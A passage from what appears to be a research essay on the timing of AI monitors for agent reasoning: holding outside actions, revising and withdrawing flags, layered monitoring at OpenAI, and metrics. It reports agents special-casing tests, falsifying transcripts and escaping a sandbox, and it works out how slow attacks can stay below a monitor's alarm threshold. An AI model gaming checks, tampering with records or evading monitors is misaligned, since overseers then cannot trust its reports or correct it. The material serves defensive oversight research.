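- **Known distributions.** The standard methods require the distributions before and after the change, and nobody has these for an agent's reasoning. The detectors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) avoid part of the problem by learning only from healthy runs and running CUSUM on how surprising new behaviour is. A fixed baseline can still become outdated when agents drift or adapt, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns.
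- **Independent observations.** Sentences repeat and build on one another. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions for dependent observations, but these still require a model of the dependence.
- **A lasting change.** In the honest ending of the coding trace, the agent considers a special case at step 3 and rejects it at step 4. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the usual criteria can be unsuitable for temporary changes, where an alarm after the change has ended may count as a miss.
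- **An equal cost for every step of delay.** A cheating agent may write fifty steps without affecting anything and then delete a database with one command. The forty-ninth step of delay costs nothing, but the fifty-first may cost everything.

The last assumption matters most for choosing a lag. If delay is harmful mainly at a few actions, a monitor can wait for more evidence during the steps between them.

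### Waiting until the next outside action

The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. A trace can harm something beyond itself only through an outside action.
2. Writing a reasoning step is not an outside action.
3. Software can hold every outside action until the monitor has judged it.

If all three are true, the agent can't do any harm between outside actions. In the cost example, q is then zero. With h = 2, waiting one sentence then cuts the expected cost from 0.62 to 0.36. In the coding trace, holding the save at step 6 guarantees that the monitor has time to read the agent's decision at step 5.

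Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of an outside action. Premise 2 depends on who can see the reasoning, and premise 3 depends on the software around the agent. The conclusion covers only harm outside the trace. Later text can still mislead the monitor, so the operator has reason to keep the early score as well.

#### Reasoning that users can see

When an application shows users the reasoning as the model writes it, premise 2 is false. Each displayed sentence is an outside action, and a false medical claim or a dangerous instruction can do harm before the agent does anything else. Itkin points out that if a monitor flags a hallucination ten tokens in, the reader has already seen a false claim. Quickest-detection theory fits this case better because each further sentence can add harm.

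The operator can delay the display so that the monitor judges each step before the user sees it. If each step takes two seconds, a four-second delay would let the monitor read the next two steps before judging the current one. An application could also hide the reasoning until the monitor has cleared it.

#### Actions that run in parallel

An agent can start a long-running command and keep reasoning, or hand part of its task to other agents. The monitor may then be waiting for the next outside action while an earlier one is still taking effect. Messages to other agents and notes saved for later sessions also count as outside actions, because both can affect events after the trace ends.

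Premise 3 therefore has to apply to each effect separately. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, built a system that does this for coding agents. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and intercepts every file change and network request that leaves it. A written policy approves or refuses most of these effects immediately. The system holds the doubtful ones until a second model or a person decides, while the agent continues working. How it holds an effect depends on the type:

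- It applies a file change to a private copy, which the operator can later save or discard.
- It holds an outgoing request and gives the agent a stand-in reply, if the agent doesn't need the real one yet.
- It must decide immediately on a request whose real reply the agent needs, such as a request for a web page.

In one example, a web guide tells an agent to install a script that will run whenever it saves a version of the code. The script could be ordinary setup or part of an attack, so the system holds the change in a private copy of the files, where the agent keeps working. When the script runs, it tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the request, and the second model then discards the script. The monitor can therefore use evidence from after the suspicious action without letting that action reach the real files.

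Hempel and colleagues tested the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On one benchmark, it reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. A strict version that refused every doubtful effect completed only 42.7% of those tasks and was no more secure. The strict version had neither the delay nor the second model's judgement, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from waiting. The system doesn't delay the text that the agent sends to its user.

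This result means the monitor can sometimes wait until after the agent proposes an action to make its decision, as long as it decides before the effect becomes impossible to undo.

#### Monitors slower than the agent

A slow monitor is safe only if the software holds actions until the monitor has judged them. According to AINews, in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rated each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, and blocking actions before they ran was still a goal for the future. Verdicts that arrive after the run can't support premise 3.

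If the software does hold each action until the monitor finishes reading, a slow monitor delays the agent but doesn't make it less safe. Suppose an agent takes an outside action every 30 seconds and the monitor needs five seconds to read. Holding each action makes the run about 17% longer. A person who needed 30 minutes to review each action would make it about 60 times longer, so people can review only rare actions this way.

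#### Harm built from many small actions

An agent could also do serious damage through actions that each look too minor to stop. In the cost example, an action with h = 0.1 would justify stopping the run only at a probability above 0.91. Twenty such actions do as much harm as one with h = 2, for which the threshold is 0.33. So when the monitor judges an action, h should be the harm the run could still do if it continued, not just the harm from that action.

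Even a monitor that adds up the evidence leaves room for slow attacks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calculates how many harmful events an attacker can cause, beyond the number expected by chance, before a sequential test raises an alarm. Apart from a small correction, the limit is

√(H × L/2),

where H is the number of episodes and L is the evidence the alarm requires. With L = 10, an attacker could cause at most about 22 extra events in 100 episodes and 224 in 10,000. The longer the attacker can continue, the lower the rate of harm at which it can stay undetected, although the total keeps growing. The calculation also assumes that the monitor observes every harmful event as it happens.

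A monitor can keep a running total of what an agent spends, deletes and sends, and limit each total until someone reviews the whole record. While the agent is only reasoning, the monitor can still wait for the next action without risk, but it has to judge each action together with the earlier ones.

#### The cost of pausing

Holding actions delays the work, and asking people to approve them takes their attention. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied an approval rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run.

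Too many approval requests can also make oversight worse. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that some users of OpenAI's coding agent avoided approvals by giving it full access or by allowing every command that began with "python". Others approved commands they didn't understand. Replacing most human approvals with review by a second agent reduced how often the coding agent stopped for a person about 200-fold. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the restricted environment. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven, of which only three required the user.

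The cost example can include the price of a pause. If waiting costs an additional c on every run, it is worthwhile with h = 2 only if

0.36 + 0.34q + c < 0.62.

When the software holds all actions, q is zero and c can be up to 0.25, or a quarter of the loss from stopping a benign run. A few seconds of an automatic monitor's time will usually be a smaller loss than that, but a person's attention may not be. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, so a reviewer at the boundary should not be the only monitor.

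The argument for waiting therefore still holds when nobody outside sees the reasoning, the software can hold back every effect that matters, and the monitor keeps track of earlier actions. Otherwise, the operator has to estimate q and may need to act on the early score.

### What a late verdict can still achieve

A monitor can judge a reasoning step after the model has moved past it and still be in time to prevent harm. If the verdict comes after the harm, its value depends on what people can undo.

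| Harm at the time of the verdict | Example | What the verdict can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable | The agent has saved a cheat, but nobody has shipped the code | Block the release and correct the file |
| Reversible | The agent has overwritten a private file with a saved earlier version | Stop the agent and restore the file |
| Irreversible | The agent has sent a confidential report to an outside partner | Prevent further leaks, warn those affected and limit the damage |

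Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of it, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. In the earlier example of the office assistant, closing the shared folder restores its settings, but the third condition fails if the partner has already opened the report.

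Many harms are only partly reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that need no undoing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that people can only compensate for, and permanent ones. A refund, for example, returns the money but not the days the customer spent without it. The paper argues that a better model or plan can't remove these losses after an incompatible action, and that only different tools can, such as tools that delay the irreversible step.

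Waiting does less damage when the operator can undo harm. In the example with h = 4, waiting one sentence was better only if q was below 0.07. If the operator can reverse 90% of the harm done during the wait, the extra harm from waiting falls from 0.68q to 0.068q, and the limit on q rises to 0.70. For permanent harm of the same size, the limit stays at 0.07.

Saving a copy before each destructive action is one way to gain that option. *Parallax* (2026) proposes such snapshots for file changes, deletions and database writes, but acknowledges that they can't undo effects on outside systems. Snapshots also become less useful with time. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after someone else had edited it, they erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved edits in separate paragraphs but couldn't resolve overlapping ones. In another test, removing a table that the agent had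 created also deleted a row added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A late verdict may therefore require careful repair instead of a simple rollback.

Operators can also misjudge what they will be able to undo. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their draft ratings for agent tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The researcher kept the draft rating in 75 cases and changed it to one that was harder to undo in 67. These results support the researchers' rule of treating an unclassified tool as irreversible until someone has shown otherwise, although they don't measure accuracy, because neither set of ratings is a reliable answer key.

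A late verdict can still limit further damage when the first harm is irreversible. If an agent has published a password, the leak can't be undone, but changing the password makes the leaked one useless. In the Hugging Face incident, a verdict on 12 July would have come a day after the break-in, but it could have prompted OpenAI to investigate a week earlier than it did.

A late verdict can also protect later runs. In July 2026, OpenAI described finding unwanted behaviour during limited internal use of a model. It paused access, built new tests from what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, then restored access under monitoring. For this purpose, a monitor can read the whole trace and take as long as it needs, provided the operator has already stopped any ongoing harm.

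## Monitoring systems that judge early and revise later

A monitor can score a step immediately and again later, so an operator doesn't have to choose a single lag. The operator can also respond differently each time. A weak early sign might lead only to closer checking, and a stronger one to a pause. The table lists three arrangements that a system can combine in one session.

| Arrangement | Lag | What the monitor reads | Possible response | Characteristic failure |
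|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional flag | None for the first score, then a few steps | The prefix, then each new step | Closer checking, fewer permissions or a pause | The monitor withdraws a correct flag, or nobody follows it up |
| Hold before each outside action | Until the next outside action | Everything so far and the proposed action | Allow, block or ask a person | Actions that look harmless one by one all pass |
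| Review when the session ends | The rest of the session | The whole trace and its results | Repair, investigate and protect later runs | The verdict comes after the harm |

In the coding trace, the monitor could put a provisional flag on step 3, where the agent notices that it could special-case two dates. The agent keeps working, but the software now checks its next change against the inputs of the failing test. At step 6, the software holds the save while the monitor reads steps 4 and 5 and the change. The software allows the save in the honest ending, where the change corrects the length of February, and blocks it in the cheating ending, where the change contains the two dates. If the agent had disguised the special case well enough to pass, a review after step 7 could still test the function on other leap years.

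The lag of a hold depends on when the agent acts, whereas in fixed-lag smoothing the lag is constant. The monitor has little more to read if the agent acts right after a suspicious step, but it may have hundreds of further steps if the agent reasons for an hour first.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues for checkpoints of this kind in its commentary on a sandbox escape. Every stage of the escape was a separate action that software could have intercepted, and persuasion can't get a model past a fixed policy that allows, blocks or escalates each action. But such a policy blocks only what its writers thought to describe. A checkpoint that also receives the provisional flags from earlier steps is more likely to detect an action that is harmful only in context.

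### How OpenAI's monitoring changed in 2026

In March, OpenAI's monitor reviewed internal coding sessions after they had ended, within 30 minutes according to AINews. It saw each full session, including the reasoning and the actions, but couldn't stop anything in it.

By July, OpenAI had added a monitor that works while the session is running. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's existing controls approved or refused actions one at a time, which didn't show where a session was heading. The new monitor follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. It was faster than the March review and had more context than action-by-action approval.

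To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The company had designed the safeguards after seeing these failures, so the test is weak evidence of how well they catch new kinds of misconduct. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. One missed command would have stopped every process the model could stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out. The low severity rating may be fair if little of value was running there, but the timeout was luck and shouldn't count in the monitor's favour. Counting it would repeat the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people.

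The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring coverage. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor all the other runs in which models used tools, and changing a monitor's lag would not have closed that gap.

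The system that OpenAI described in August starts with classifiers that read the model's activations at every token. These classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. For the more capable Astra, it extended the requirement to all uses that involve tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

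The first signal in this system can come within one token, but the response takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. An agent that takes an outside action every 30 seconds could take 120 in that hour. Some harm takes only seconds, though a breach may unfold over days and the teams can act sooner.

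In July, the monitor could pause the activity first and ask the user afterwards, whereas the August procedure lets the activity continue while people investigate. Pausing first wastes time on every false alarm, which may matter a great deal if the alarm stops a large training run. But in the cost example, stopping was the better choice even at a low probability when the possible harm was large, as it is when a critical boundary is breached. Temporarily blocking outside actions would be a useful compromise, because the model could continue reasoning while the teams examined the alert.

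By October, OpenAI listed four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that activation probes detect it in real time.

An invented example shows why a company would build such layers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions contain misconduct. The probes flag 95% of these and 5% of the clean sessions. A reviewer checks the flagged sessions, and an investigator then checks the ones the reviewer confirms. Each confirms 90% of the correct flags they receive and 10% of the false ones.

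| Layer | Faulty sessions flagged | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 95 | 4,995 |
| Reviewer | 86 | 500 |
| Investigator | 77 | 50 |

People then receive about 127 alerts, most of them correct, instead of more than 5,000 that are nearly all false. However, the system misses 23 faulty sessions. The probes miss five, which never reach the later layers, and the later layers wrongly clear the other 18. These figures assume that each layer performs equally well on every kind of case. If the investigator misjudges the same sessions as the reviewer, it will clear fewer correct flags but also fewer false ones.

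After an alert, operators also have to find the right run. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which it calls a way to track and stop AI workloads. When hundreds of agents run in parallel, finding and stopping the right ones quickly may save as much time as using a faster monitor.

### When later text should clear a flag

Bayes' rule applies equally to innocent and incriminating evidence, but an admission should usually be stronger grounds for raising a flag than an innocent explanation is for clearing one. A benign agent rarely admits to cheating, while a cheating agent can also write an innocent explanation.

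Suppose a monitor flags a step, putting the probability of cheating at 0.66, and the agent then explains the step. If 80% of benign agents and 60% of cheating agents would write such an explanation, it multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the probability falls only to 0.60. Suppose instead that the monitor inspects the saved file and finds no special case, which would happen with 95% of benign agents and 5% of cheating ones. This divides the odds by 19, and the probability falls to 0.09.

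The monitor should also count the explanation only once. If the agent repeats it in two later summaries and the monitor treats each repetition as new evidence, the probability falls to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would then clear the agent only because it repeated itself.

Later normal behaviour is also weaker evidence about the earlier step than it may appear. In the two-state example, the probability of cheating at step 2 was 0.66 after one normal sentence and two suspicious ones. The table shows how the estimates change if the agent then writes only normal sentences.

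| Further normal sentences | Probability of cheating at step 2 | Probability of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The estimate for step 2 never falls below 0.32, however many normal sentences follow, because those sentences are mainly evidence that the agent has stopped cheating and only weak evidence that it never started. A system that keeps only the current score would lose the flag after a few sentences.

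Lifting a restriction and withdrawing a flag should therefore be separate decisions. After four normal sentences, the operator might let the agent work freely again but keep the flag on step 2 for the final review. If the suspicious step left something behind, such as a copied file of test answers, the operator should also keep that file restricted. Time alone shouldn't clear a flag, because an agent could then wait it out.

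An operator can use two thresholds, for instance raising a flag when the probability passes 0.5 and withdrawing it only when the probability falls below 0.2. The gap stops the flag from switching on and off when the probability hovers around a single value. In the table, normal sentences would never clear the flag on step 2, so someone would have to check the agent's work.

A rule for withdrawing flags can also be too strict. If a monitor never withdrew a flag, false alarms would accumulate over a long session. Many clean sessions would then end with a false accusation on record, and reviewers might stop taking the flags seriously. When an agent considers a forbidden option and drops it, the monitor should be able to withdraw the flag, provided that the agent's later actions match what it wrote.

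The record should also distinguish a mistaken flag from a repaired error. If the agent corrects a false equation, the monitor should mark the error as repaired and leave the flag in place. It should withdraw the flag only if the monitor misread the line.

Who clears a flag may matter as much as the rule for clearing it. In the July system, the user decided, and the user knows the task best but also wants it finished. The August procedure gives the decision to safety, security and research teams and treats doubt as a reason to pause. Users can reasonably dismiss minor flags, but someone with less interest in continuing the run should review a possible security breach. The agent can provide evidence, but its statement that a flag is false shouldn't be enough to clear it.

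### Who sees withdrawn flags and what remains on record

Yeadon's monitors withdrew some correct flags when they revised their first verdicts, so an operator can't assume that a step was harmless because its flag was withdrawn. A second reader should examine all the serious withdrawn flags and a sample of the rest, preferably without first seeing why the monitor withdrew them.

Weak flags can also matter together. Suppose 30 sessions each have a 10% probability of misconduct. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least one session contains misconduct is

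1 − 0.9^30 = 96%.

If all 30 flags come from the same harmless quirk in the software, the chance could still be 10%. Someone has to compare the sessions to find out, which is impossible if the monitor deletes flags as it clears them.

An alert can fail to reach the right people even if nobody withdraws it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about it. Those leaders needed the earlier observations, including those that had seemed minor at the time, and giving each monitor more context wouldn't have solved this problem.

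For each flag, the operator should therefore keep:

- the first score and the exact prefix behind it
- every later score, with the text or result that changed it
- the version of the monitor and its threshold
- who confirmed or withdrew the flag, when and why
- any action the software held, blocked or released

The system should save the first score at the time, before hindsight can influence it. The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the record. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the evaluation organisation METR investigated the July incident and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes it found were small, but it couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately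 receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, the software around the agent should write the log that an investigator relies on.

Outsiders will see only a small part of these records. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases, and came with six reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A count of withdrawn flags, with the results of a second review, would be useful evidence in that documentation. Without it, a low number of confirmed incidents could mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitor clears flags too easily.

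The same problem affects research that measures behaviour through monitoring, one of the approaches in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). If a new version of the monitor withdraws twice as many correct flags, the measured rate of misconduct falls even though the model hasn't changed.

### Measuring a system that revises its verdicts

Ordinary recall gives the same credit for a flag raised an hour before the harm as for one raised a day after it. A system that revises its verdicts needs at least four measures:

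- the share of harmful sessions it stops before the harmful action
- the number of false alarms per session, with provisional flags and actual interruptions counted separately
- the time between the response and the harm
- the share of correct flags it withdraws

Three hypothetical systems each monitor 1,000 sessions, of which 50 are harmful. The first stops a session as soon as it raises a flag. The second raises the same flags but interrupts a session only after later steps confirm them. The third reads each session after it ends.

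| Measure | Stop at first flag | Confirm first | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged in the final verdict | 40 | 36 | 45 |
| Harmful sessions stopped in time | 38 | 30 | 0 |
| Clean sessions flagged in the final verdict | 190 | 38 | 19 |
| Clean sessions interrupted | 190 | 38 | 0 |
| Correct flags withdrawn | – | 4 of 40 | – |
| False flags withdrawn | – | 152 of 190 | – |

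The final review has the best recall, at 90%, but prevents none of the harm in these sessions. Confirming first prevents eight fewer harms than stopping at once, because the monitor withdraws four correct flags and confirms another four too late. But it also avoids 152 needless interruptions, so it is better than stopping at once if one harm is less serious than 152/8 = 19 needless interruptions.

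The second system would do better if it held outside actions while a flag was provisional. Its four late confirmations would then come in time, so it would prevent 34 harms, four fewer than the first system. Ignoring the time lost to the holds, confirming first would be better as long as one harm was less serious than 38 needless interruptions.

The number of false alarms per session can mislead when sessions differ in length. An agent that sets off one false alarm in every 25 hours of work averages 0.04 per one-hour session but 1.6 per 40-hour session. An operator should also report the rate per hour, especially for agents that work for days.

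Time gained should be measured between clearly defined start and end points. If a monitor flags a step at minute 10, someone pauses the agent at minute 25, and the harm would have come at minute 40, the useful margin is 15 minutes. Counting from the flag would give 30 minutes, which includes the 15 minutes it took to respond. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the July break-in. That would have left ample time for the company's two 30-minute periods, but a flag raised 40 minutes before the harm might not leave enough.

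Averages can be misleading here too. If one verdict comes a day early and nine come five minutes late, the average margin is

(1,440 − 9 × 5)/10 = 139.5 minutes,

although the monitor was too late in nine cases out of ten. The share stopped in time should therefore come first, followed by the spread of the margins. Sessions that the monitor missed belong in that share as failures, or a monitor could improve its result by flagging only the easiest cases.

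Stopping an agent early also prevents researchers from seeing whether it would have gone on to do harm. Recorded incidents avoid this problem because the harm and its timing are known, so researchers can run the monitor over the recording and note when it would have raised the alarm. OpenAI did something similar with its auto-review model, which checks actions that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. Blocking the first dangerous action would matter most, since the later ones may depend on it. But a recording can't show what a persistent agent would have tried after being blocked. Finding that out requires a live replay like the one in July, in which the agent can respond but may not misbehave in the same way again.

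Recorded incidents also include only misconduct that someone eventually noticed. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic alongside its tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Audits can find what the monitor missed, but random samples have to be large when misconduct is rare. If reviewers examine 1,000 random unflagged sessions and find no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 300 missed cases in 100,000 sessions. Reviewers will usually find more misconduct by concentrating on withdrawn flags and scores just below the threshold, but they still need a random sample to estimate how much the monitor misses in sessions it scores low throughout.
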